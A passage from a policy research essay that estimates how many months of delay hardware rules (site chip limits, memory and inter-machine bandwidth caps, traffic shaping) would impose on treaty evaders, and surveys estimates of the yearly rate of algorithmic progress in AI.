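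If we use hardware cost as a proxy for compute, the memory limit raises M from 4.3 to between 6.5 and 8.6. That adds 4 to 8 months if algorithms improve 3× a year, and 1 to 2 months if they improve 60× a year. Cost is a rough proxy because the evader may switch to a different type of chip. The memory limit has a larger effect on the number of sites, which rises from 34 to about 170. This increase matters mostly for detection and is not included in the months.

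The memory limit also has no effect at 10^24 FLOP, where M stays at 1.3, because the cheapest run of that size in Rahman's results already uses sites with exactly 1,280 gigabytes. At 10^25 FLOP, the limit adds cost only when connections between sites are slow. With links of 300 megabits per second or faster, the cheapest hardware in Rahman's results is again within the limit.

### A cap on the links between machines

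The two machines in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test cluster had a 100-gigabit link between them. A small program on each machine counted the bytes and packets moving between and within the machines, and sent its readings to a database every 15 seconds. The database raised an alert when traffic stayed above a limit. In a real agreement, an inspector would propose the limit and supply the software, and the chip owner would install it and vouch for the readings.

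They ran three kinds of work on this cluster:

- **Ordinary training.** Further training of two existing language models, one of them Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines on average.
- **Inference.** Image generation was the most demanding case and peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. Text needed less, and video had long quiet stretches because each clip takes a lot of computing.
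- **Low-communication training.** With the two machines synchronising only every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and arrived in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

The alert threshold was 1 megabyte per second, so the system easily caught the low-communication run. But M depends on how much a cap slows training, not on whether the run is caught. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that reasonable limits would make training about 100 times slower, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the same figure as an example of what such a cap should achieve. Both offer 100× as an aim rather than a measurement. A 100× penalty equals 50 months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, or 13 months at 60× a year.

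The traffic figures allow a rough check. At 2 gigabytes per second, the 10 terabytes of the ordinary run correspond to about 80 minutes of training. If the cap were a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second, the 100 gigabytes of the low-communication run would take 28 hours to send. Assuming both runs did a similar amount of training, the slowdown would be about 20×, which is a delay of 33 months at 3× a year.

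Rahman's simulation suggests a higher figure for large models. Its slowest links carry 10 megabits (1.25 megabytes) per second, almost the same as the cap. At that speed, M for a run of 10^25 FLOP is about 260 with waiting included, equivalent to 61 months of algorithmic progress. The simulated run trains a model of 310 billion parameters, nearly forty times as large as the one on the test cluster, so each synchronisation moves far more data. A target of 100× is therefore plausible, but whether a given cap achieves it depends on the size of the model, the number of chips in each group and how often the groups synchronise.

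The prototype is weak evidence about a determined evader. The software runs on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to falsify. The prototype's four chips also poorly represent a data centre. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the cap even in legitimate use, so a working version would need an exception for that.

### Lucid Computing's traffic shaping

Lucid Computing caps traffic at 1 gigabit per second for each rack of 72 chips, averaged over a minute. That is about 1.7 megabytes per second per chip, roughly three times what the prototype would allow. Each rack forms one pod, with only as much memory as it needs to serve the largest permitted model. A router sends every incoming request to a random pod, so that one pod cannot reliably pass data to another.

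The 350× estimate is for a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times as many as Lucid Computing assumes for the largest current models. Training it would take about 480 terabytes of memory, and a rack has 30.5 terabytes, so one copy of the model would have to span 16 racks. Each training token would require 30 transfers between racks, 15 in the forward pass and 15 in the backward pass. Because of the random routing, only one message in 16 would reach a rack that could use it.

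A rack could process 12,000 training tokens per second without the restrictions. With them, its link could carry the data for about eight tokens per second, which makes training 1,500 times slower. Lucid Computing then allows for an evader who compresses the data fourfold, which lowers the slowdown to about 370×. It rounds this down to 350×. Its central estimates are between 1,000× and 10,000×.

These numbers should be treated with caution. Lucid Computing is a vendor assessing its own design. An AI research tool, which the company names as "Claude/Fable Deep Research", generated the appendix that contains the estimates. Nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it, though the company says it is working on a version for testing. The arithmetic behind the 350× figure is correct, but it depends on guesses about a model that does not exist.

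The result also depends on how the regulator sets up the system. The multiplier scales inversely with the cap, so a cap of 10 gigabits per second would give 35× and reduce the delay at 3× a year from 64 months to 39. The estimate assumes that auditors decide at random which racks each router serves. If the owner decided, the multiplier could be as low as 25×, or 35 months. Even with random assignment, it would fall to about 140×, or 54 months, if two techniques that nobody has shown to work at this scale both succeeded. The highest central estimate is 400 times the 25× figure, but the delays range only from 35 to 101 months.

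Lucid Computing's multiplier also holds the model fixed, but an evader might reach the same quality at a lower penalty with a smaller model that needs less traffic between racks. This becomes more likely as algorithms improve. By the time the compute requirement has fallen 350-fold, the best model size for the same capability might have fallen by about the square root of that, from 60 trillion parameters to 3.2 trillion. By Lucid Computing's figures, training a model of that size would take about 26 terabytes of memory, which a single rack has. Most of the penalty would then have disappeared before the 64 months were over, so the formula probably overstates the delay for this design at the headline multiplier.

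### The four rules on one scale

The table compares the four rules. The range for the bandwidth cap starts at the figure from the rough check on the prototype's traffic and ends at the figure for Rahman's slowest links.

| Rule | Case | M | Months at 3× | Months at 10× | Months at 60× | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents per site | 10^25 FLOP, 100 Mbps links | 4.3 | 16 | 7.6 | 4.3 | Simulation |
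| The same, plus 1,280 GB of memory | 10^25 FLOP | 6.5–8.6 | 20–24 | 10–11 | 5.5–6.3 | Simulated hardware cost |
| Cap of about 1 MB per second between machines | 8 billion to 310 billion parameters | 20–260 | 33–61 | 16–29 | 9–16 | Small experiment and simulation |
| Traffic shaping | 60 trillion parameters | 350 | 64 | 31 | 17 | Lower bound on paper |

Traffic shaping's estimated delay is four times that of the 16-chip limit, and much of the gap comes from comparing runs of different sizes. Lucid Computing's reference run is about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the size of the run in the first row. At 10^26 FLOP, the 16-chip limit already has an M of about 180 and a delay of 57 months. A fair comparison would need estimates for both rules at the same size of run, and nobody has published those.

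The first two rules restrict what an owner can do with unregistered hardware, and the other two restrict registered data centres. A treaty would need both kinds, but their penalties would not multiply, because an evader could use whichever pool of chips carried the smaller penalty. With a penalty of 4.3 for the 16-chip limit and 350 for traffic shaping, an evader who could get enough unregistered chips would be delayed by 16 months, rather than the 80 months that multiplying the penalties would give. Tightening traffic shaping would not lengthen that delay until the penalty for the 16-chip limit had also reached 350. Rahman also considers capping bandwidth on ordinary internet connections, which would slow unregistered sites directly, but rejects this as an extreme burden on everyone else.

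### Nvidia's A800 and H800

The United States has already tried a rule on link speed, though for exports rather than for monitoring data centres. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the export rule of October 2022 restricted a chip only if it exceeded a performance threshold and its links could also carry at least 600 gigabytes per second in total. Nvidia responded with versions for China that were basically the same chips with slower links. The A800 has a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600 in the A100, as Fudzilla reported. The H800 has 400, compared with 900 in the H100. The slower links put Chinese developers who bought these chips at the same kind of disadvantage as evaders, although the sales were legal.

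Early estimates of that cost were low. In May 2023, The Japan Times (2023) reported that industry experts expected the H800 to take 10% to 30% longer on some AI tasks than Nvidia's fastest chips and thought it could double some costs. A fuller version of the story in Asia Financial attributes an estimate of a 10–30% slowdown to Naveen Rao, then chief executive of MosaicML, which helped customers run AI models on limited hardware. It also quotes an anonymous industry source on the worse case, in which a training run costs $20 million instead of $10 million. The source thought this would not stop a company like Alibaba.

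A slowdown of 10% to 30% is an M of 1.1 to 1.3, or 1 to 3 months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. A doubling of cost would be 7.6 months. But these forecasts were made before Nvidia had shipped the H800 in high volumes.

The best later evidence comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company designed the model around the chips' slow links. DeepSeek avoided a way of dividing the work that depends on fast connections inside a machine, and it limited how many machines each token's data could visit. The chips ran at 39% to 44% of their rated speed, depending on how operations are counted. This is about the same as the 38% to 43% for Llama 3, which Meta trained on unrestricted H100s.

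This comparison makes the H800's penalty look close to zero, which is too low. Zhao and colleagues measure against the chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, although DeepSeek did part of the training in a faster 8-bit format. They also report that up to 20 of each chip's processing units handled communication instead of training. An H800 has 132 such units, so if all 20 could otherwise have done useful work, the loss would be a factor of 1.18, which is within the range of the 2023 forecasts. The 1.18 is probably an upper limit for this one loss, because training on H100s needs some communication too.

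Differences in method were far larger than any of these penalties. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, against 30.84 million on H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model, an elevenfold difference even though the H800 is the slower chip. Most of the difference comes from the design of DeepSeek-V3, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token and needs about a tenth as many operations per token as the Llama model, by Zhao and colleagues' figures. The two models are not equally good, so the ratio is not an exact measure of algorithmic progress, but it is much larger than a penalty of 1.3.

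The H800 is weak evidence about the effect of the much tighter caps in the verification proposals. Its links are 2.25 times slower than the H100's, while a cap of 1 megabyte per second is 400,000 times lower than the H800's link speed. Nvidia also did not slow the connections between machines, and DeepSeek gave each machine eight fast network links to make up for some of the lost bandwidth.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the US Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". According to the agency's summary, the new rule dropped link speed as a criterion and judged chips by their total processing performance and their performance relative to their size. The ban then covered both the A800 and the H800.

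## Four views of what the number of months means

A regulator could interpret the finding that the 16-chip limit is worth 16 months in four ways. Some researchers would use the figure only to compare one rule with another. Others would take it as a warning that hardware rules become less effective over time. A third group would doubt that it applies to an evader, and a fourth would care less about the delay than about how conspicuous the extra hardware makes the evader. These researchers wrote about algorithmic progress or compute rules in general, not about evasion penalties in months, so applying their arguments here is an inference. The views also overlap, and some of the researchers hold two of them.

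### A common unit for comparing rules

OpenAI once compared compute from different years to dollars that need adjusting for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Effective compute, as Epoch AI defines it, makes that adjustment, and converting a penalty into months of algorithmic progress applies the same adjustment in reverse. The conversion is rough, but so are the price indices economists use to compare wages across decades.

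An error in g changes every delay by the same proportion, so it never changes the order of two rules. A regulator can therefore choose between two designs with a rough estimate of g, but needs a good estimate to know how many months of delay a rule causes.

Rahman's simulator follows this approach, although it expresses losses in compute and dollars rather than months. Comparing many hardware configurations on one scale showed that the 16-chip limit doesn't account for memory. Earlier cluster thresholds, including one in a US executive order in force from 2023 to 2025, didn't either. Users can also enter their own assumptions to check whether a ranking still holds.

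*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how long lost compute would delay AI progress, though for a developer operating legally. It measures capability by the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. In its 2025 forecast, OpenAI's compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Agents then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than they otherwise would. The same compute shortfall can therefore delay some capabilities more than others. This has little effect on comparisons between rules, as long as the analyst uses the same target for each.

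### A short reprieve unless research slows too

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't withdraw a widely known training method, though they can repair a subverted monitoring scheme.

Better methods weaken a compute limit in two ways. They let developers train dangerous models in monitored data centres without exceeding the legal threshold, so the threshold has to fall. They also let developers train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. Barnett concludes that governments would likely need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

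Barnett has a general halt to AI development in mind. For the 16-chip limit's penalty of 4.3, "a few months" is right only if algorithms improve very fast. The delay is 4.3 months if they improve 60× a year, but 16 months at 3×. The argument still has force at the slower rate, because tightening a hardware rule has diminishing returns. If algorithms kept improving 3× a year, hardware rules alone would need a penalty of about 52 to match the 43-month delay that a penalty of 4.3 gives at Rahman's treaty rate of 1.5× a year.

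The same arithmetic applies to a safety margin. Scher and colleagues set their ban on training below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. A tenfold buffer would last 25 months if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a halt needs both chip controls and research restrictions, because progress in algorithms and data would continue if governments controlled only compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even though researchers need chips for their experiments. Barnett estimated how much compute the original researchers used for each of 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Either a cap of eight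 H100s or a cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them.

The estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale, so the innovations may have taken more compute than estimated. But researchers under a cap would use their chips more carefully. Compute requirements are also rising. If the trend continues, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and caps that do little today could then slow research.

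A research ban would also be hard to enforce because much of the research needs few chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. Testing ideas at scale takes more compute and is easier to detect. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a ban, from rewards for whistleblowers to AI systems that review a company's code. He informally guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Rahman's figure of 1.5× a year is more cautious, since it keeps more than a third of today's pace on a logarithmic scale. Both figures could be too hopeful if AI systems take over most of the research, because AI systems can be copied and are harder to find than human researchers.

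### A clock that runs unevenly

The formula applies the same rate of algorithmic progress to everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes this assumption, since it traces most of the measured gains to innovations that save more compute in larger runs. An evader with a fixed stock of chips would miss part of those gains and have to wait longer than the formula predicts.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes a more moderate position. It separates innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large training runs, and finds that the most valuable ones are in the second group. Hardware controls therefore can't stop progress, but they probably slow it. The paper also recommends some oversight of algorithmic research, so its conclusions partly support Barnett and Scher.

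Hardware rules might also slow the discovery of new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a standard model from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of current algorithms and E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. A higher β means new improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better, while λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth rate of E halves the rate of algorithmic progress.

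If a rule froze E, algorithmic progress would slow each year. Suppose β is 1, a value chosen for illustration, so that a fixed E adds the same absolute amount to A each year. Starting from today's pace of 3× a year, algorithms would cancel a penalty of 1.3 in 3.3 months, instead of 2.9 if that pace held steady. A penalty of 4.3 would take 36 months instead of 16, and one of 350 would take more than 300 years instead of 64 months. The assumption of a steady pace therefore matters most for the largest penalties, though the 300-year figure isn't a forecast. The slowdown requires a freeze on everyone's experiments. If researchers elsewhere continue and the evader can copy their methods, the steady 3× pace still applies.

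This model assumes that compute is the only input that limits research, an assumption its authors call contestable. Barnett's catalogue seems to be evidence against that assumption, though it counts innovations without measuring how much each one saved. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, is the most important scale-dependent innovation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. According to Barnett, its inventors needed only about 4×10^19 FLOP and a single machine with eight chips. So an idea can take little compute to discover even if most of its benefit goes to developers who can afford large runs.

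### Extra hardware as exposure

A penalty adds months in proportion to the logarithm of M but hardware in proportion to M. This difference matters to researchers who care mainly about catching evaders. Rahman argues that a memory limit still allows evasion but makes it expensive and complicated, which strengthens every other way of detecting it. An evader with more sites has to buy more chips, find more buildings and hire more people, any of whom might report the operation.

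Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of exposing the whole operation, independently of the others. An evader who runs 34 sites for 740 days would then have a 50% chance of staying hidden. The memory limit would require roughly 170 sites, which lowers that chance to 3%. The same limit adds only 4 to 8 months when measured in algorithmic progress at 3× a year.

The 1% is invented, and real sites are not independent, since one informer in a purchasing department could expose all of them. But the pattern does not depend on the 1%. With independent sites, if an operation has a chance s of staying hidden without a penalty, and the penalty multiplies its number of sites by M, the chance becomes s^M. Doubling M therefore squares that chance.

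Rahman notes that a shorter run gives investigators less time but requires evaders to use more sites at once. In the calculation above, these effects cancel out because only the total number of site-years matters.

Detection deters evaders only if they expect consequences. Barnett argues that an agreement needs credible deterrence, including military force in extreme cases. Detection may also come too late if authorities find the operation after training has finished, because nobody can verify that every copy of a dangerous model is gone.

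This argument is much stronger against companies than against governments. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but not against states, which can keep their staff out of reach of a foreign reward scheme.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why the same progress can help both an evader and the developers it is trying to catch up with. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training, so cheaper chips raise it as well as better algorithms. As efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys higher performance (the performance effect). In their example, a large investor is the first to reach a dangerous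 capability, X. By the time a smaller company reaches X, the large investor has reached a more dangerous one, Y.

Although Pilz and colleagues don't discuss evasion penalties, an evader with a penalty of M resembles a developer with 1/M as much compute. The access effect determines how long the evader takes to reach today's frontier. The performance effect is relevant to the evader's lag, because the frontier moves in the meantime. If the evader and an unhindered developer have the same constant amount of hardware, the evader eventually reaches today's frontier but gets no closer to the unhindered developer.

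Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use the term "critical period" for the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to many others. Governments may want to lengthen this period, for example by limiting irresponsible developers' access to compute. Leading developers could use the extra months to build defences, such as tools that find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

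Under a treaty that halts frontier training, developers who comply no longer push the frontier forward, but the access effect still helps evaders. An evader's lag behind the best legal model therefore shrinks every month and can eventually turn into a lead. Pilz and colleagues similarly expect coordinated pauses to work only while few developers can reach the dangerous capability. The shrinking lag helps explain why Barnett and Scher, who have a halt in mind, are less reassured by 16 months than a government that only wants to stay ahead of a rival would be.

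In the basic model, every developer gets the same improvements, spends a constant amount and can use only models it has trained. In practice, leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and publish less about their methods, both of which increase the lag. Secrecy also lengthens the waiting time, because an evader then gets new methods only through leaks, staff who change jobs or independent rediscovery. But if a leader publishes a model's parameters, or someone steals them, the evader has the capability immediately, however large M is.

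### Where the views part

These views differ first on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 60× a year, hardware rules with small penalties gain so little time that Barnett's case for research restrictions is hard to avoid. At 3× a year, the same rules gain a year or more, which may be enough to prepare defences. The rate doesn't affect the use of months to rank rules, or the argument about exposure.

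The views also differ on whether an evader benefits from algorithmic progress. If most of the gains depend on growing compute or stay secret inside leading companies, the calculated delay is too short and hardware rules stay effective longer than Barnett and Scher fear. If an evader can get the full benefit of published methods, the formula is about right.

The penalty may change while the evader waits. It could shrink if better methods let smaller models reach the same capability, or grow if the evader attempts larger runs under a memory limit. Either change could reverse a ranking based on today's penalties, so it matters even to an analyst who uses months only for comparison.

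Finally, compute may not be the right unit. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says that training a model to reason can add far more capability per operation than initial training. For OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for the initial training of GPT-4o. Ansari adds that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically needs less than 1% of the compute of its initial training. An evader who starts from an existing model may therefore need too little compute for a penalty of 4.3 to matter. For an evader who starts from nothing and needs 170 sites, the risk of discovery may matter more than the delay.

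## How fast algorithms improve, and why the estimates disagree

Estimates of g, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, range from about 3× to 60×. They disagree partly because the data are limited. The studies also cover different years and different stages of training, and some measure how quickly developers catch up with an existing model rather than how quickly the best developers advance.

### Two ways to measure the rate

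Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from existing models, using each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. The data sets are small because developers often keep the compute secret and because a benchmark (a standard test) stops being informative once most models score near the top.

One method is to find the first model to reach a fixed score, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. If the first used 10^25 FLOP and the most efficient model a year later used 10^24, the rate of improvement is 10× a year. This method requires few assumptions, but each trend line may depend on a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 5^12, or about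 240 million times. It is more plausible that OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI.

The estimate also depends on which target score the researcher picks. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, found that the choice of benchmark and threshold could change the estimated rate by about a factor of ten. Early models can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so little of the improvement counts as algorithmic. They might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, and then nearly all the improvement counts as algorithmic.

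The other method is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and date. It can use every model in the data set, including those that set no record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this by adding time to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which developers learn to get more out of each parameter and each token. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of g = e^(a+b) each year. This method gives a wrong rate if the formula is wrong, however many models the researcher includes.

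### The main estimates

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring each by how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or a collection of news articles. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. Epoch AI reports a later recalculation with updated data that kept the central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×. The wider interval includes almost every central estimate published since.

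*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, measures capability by benchmark scores instead. No single benchmark covers both weak and strong models, so the study combines 38 of them. It gives each of 179 models a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, on a scale where a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half the marks. It then assumes that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

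C = k·ln F + b

The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of a developer's algorithms and data. To measure k separately from b, the study compares models only within families that share a training recipe. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Llama and Llama 2 give 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 has a lower slope and gives 20×, for no known reason. Including the statistical error within each family, the range is 1× to 50×. At 1× a year there is no algorithmic progress, so waiting would not help the evader. The same study also tracked the least compute needed to reach fixed capability levels, and found a median of 10× a year with a range of 2× to 400×.

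MIRI used the tracing method in its December 2025 estimate of 16× to 60× a year. It took models from 2023 to 2025, with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a separate trend line for each capability level. The median line fell 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average fell nearly 60×. Scher, who did the analysis, expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

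Critics objected that a few inefficient large models drove this result. If a developer reaches a new score using far more compute than necessary, the next developer who matches it with less compute appears to have made a large algorithmic advance. The main candidates were Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. For a penalty of 4.3, that drop adds about nine days to the delay, so these two models don't explain the high estimate.

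The method has other problems that are harder to dismiss. Newer developers may tune their models to the benchmarks, and newer models often reason at length before answering, so they use more compute at inference to reach the same score. The method also selects the lowest compute figure at each level, so a model is more likely to set the trend if Epoch AI's database underestimates its compute.

In February 2026, Anson Ho, who worked on both statistical studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. The estimate covers all training, including the later stages that the 2024 study left out. It is a judgement, and Ho warned that it might change from day to day. A simple comparison implies a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice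 exam.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also estimates that algorithms improve by about 3× a year, based on what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell 5× to 10× a year. The paper isolates the 3× due to algorithms by looking only at open-weight models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can host them, and then dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

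The match with the 2024 estimate is weaker support than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, not training them. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which uses more training compute. The trend also varied greatly with model quality. Before the adjustments for competition and hardware, prices fell 31× a year for the highest scores on a graduate-level science test and 1.7× a year for the lowest.

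The table converts the training estimates into months for a penalty of 4.3. The longest delay in each row belongs to the slowest rate.

| Estimate | Evidence | Rate per year | Range | Delay at M = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.5–64× (95%, recalculated) | 18 months (4.2–43) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks, slopes from three model families | 6× | 1–50× (across families) | 9.8 months (4.5 to no limit) |
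| MIRI | Least compute per score, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around a guess of 20×) | 4.3–6.3 months (3.3–25) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 7.6 months (4.5–25) |

### When developers have unequal algorithms

In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, algorithmic quality depends only on the date, which implies that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this assumption can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction.

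Suppose two developers release models in the same year, and one has both better algorithms and more training data. Its model makes fewer errors for both reasons, but the formula includes only the difference in data, so it attributes the whole improvement to data. It then overestimates how much scaling up helps, and attributes too much of the improvement over time to growing data sets and too little to algorithms. If developers with better algorithms instead use less data, perhaps because they can beat their competitors without more, the formula underestimates the value of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

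Whitfill tested the size of the effect by generating artificial results from the real data-set sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress in data efficiency of 45% a year. The formula gave a rate of 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. A delay calculated from these rates would be 2.7 times the true length in the first case and about half the true length in the second. The numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, and Whitfill does not claim to know which correlation is right.

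Ho and colleagues' fit may greatly overestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. It gives an exponent β on training data of about 0.04, while experiments with fixed algorithms give about 0.37. The rate has β in its denominator, so Whitfill calculates, as a first rough estimate, that the fit overstates it about ninefold. Dividing the rate by nine would turn a 16-month delay into one of 12 years.

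At least part of the gap between the exponents probably has a simpler cause. The exponent of 0.37 applies only to error above a floor, while Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no floor, so its exponent applies to the total error. In the re-fitted Chinchilla law, the data term is only about a tenth of the total error for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, so an exponent of 0.37 would appear as about 0.04 in a formula without a floor. Leaving out the floor also shrinks the measured effect of time, and the two changes largely cancel in the estimated rate of progress. Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor made little difference to their halving time. Whitfill's general criticism still holds, but the factor of nine is weak evidence for the size of the bias.

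*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of this problem by measuring the effect of compute within model families that share a recipe, but k then depends on only twelve models from one company. Whitfill recommends experiments that vary compute and algorithms separately. These would remove the bias, but they would need a lot of compute to be informative about large models.

### Training after the first stage

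Developers pre-train a modern model to predict a huge amount of text, then post-train it to improve its behaviour and reasoning. Ho and colleagues excluded post-training because they wanted to measure the efficiency of pre-training. Their measure would have missed most of the improvement from post-training anyway, since a model can become much better at solving problems without becoming better at predicting Wikipedia.

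Benchmark scores reflect post-training, but the compute figures mostly leave it out, because few developers publish how much compute they use for it. An estimate based on scores therefore counts some gains from this uncounted compute as algorithmic progress. So 3× a year is too low as a rate for all training, while the rates based on benchmarks may be too high.

Few estimates exist for post-training alone. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly 10× more compute on science and mathematics benchmarks, but that was a single advance, not an annual rate. The AI company Anthropic has published an informal figure of 3× a year without explaining it. If pre-training and post-training each improved 3× a year and the gains multiplied, the combined rate would be 9× a year, close to Ho's best guess, and a penalty of 4.3 would mean a delay of 8 months instead of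 16.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) defines algorithmic progress much more narrowly. It estimates that improvements to the core learning method, excluding the Transformer itself, have raised compute efficiency by less than 10× in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, offsetting a 4.3× compute penalty would take more than five years. Most other gains come from better data, copying larger models, or tuning software to particular chips, which eventually reaches a limit.

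As a check, the essay compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that matches it and costs $73 to train. It attributes the 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6×), better learning methods (5×), software optimisation (2.5×) and better data (8×). This breakdown is a guess by an author with no experience of training language models. But leaving out hardware gives a saving of 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year, at the low end of Ho's range.

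The broader definition is more useful for a hardware rule because an evader who can buy or download better training data needs less compute, even if the improvement isn't called algorithmic. Savings from better use of the chips are different. The waiting factor W already covers idle chips, so counting the same speed-up in both W and g would shorten the estimated delay twice.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

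MIRI's rate describes catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model already had. Frontier progress is a separate quantity, the extra capability that better methods give the leading developers for the same compute. Measuring it requires knowing how old methods would have performed with far more compute, and usually nobody has tried this.

Catching up is easier because later developers know that the capability is achievable, may learn how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Training a small model to imitate a larger one is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, but this more than thirtyfold reduction is available only to someone who already has BERT. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for a known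 capability but does not let the largest training runs reach a new one.

The right rate therefore depends on whether the regulator cares about the waiting time or the lag. If some developer has already released a model with the capability in question, catch-up progress is the right measure for the waiting time. At MIRI's rates of 16× to 60× a year, catch-up progress offsets a 4.3× penalty in 4 to 6 months. Applying these rates to an evader assumes that it can learn from other developers' models as ordinary developers do.

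The lag depends on how fast the frontier was moving, so it should be calculated from the frontier's rate of algorithmic progress. The closest available estimate is 6× a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which covers the most capable models except those known to be distilled. At that rate, the lag is 9.8 months for equal and constant amounts of compute. If the leaders' training compute also grows 4.8× a year, as in Rahman's figures, the lag starts at 5.2 months and then widens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also finds a rate of about 9× a year for the developers with the best algorithms, so the frontier rate depends on whether the analyst follows those developers or the most capable models.

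If a treaty stops development before anyone reaches a dangerous capability, an evader has no stronger model to copy and no proof that the capability is achievable. Even the waiting time then depends on the frontier rate, and using MIRI's figures would make the rule look weaker than it is. Those figures fit better when the dangerous model already exists and the rule is meant to stop others from reproducing it.

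### Evidence from late 2026

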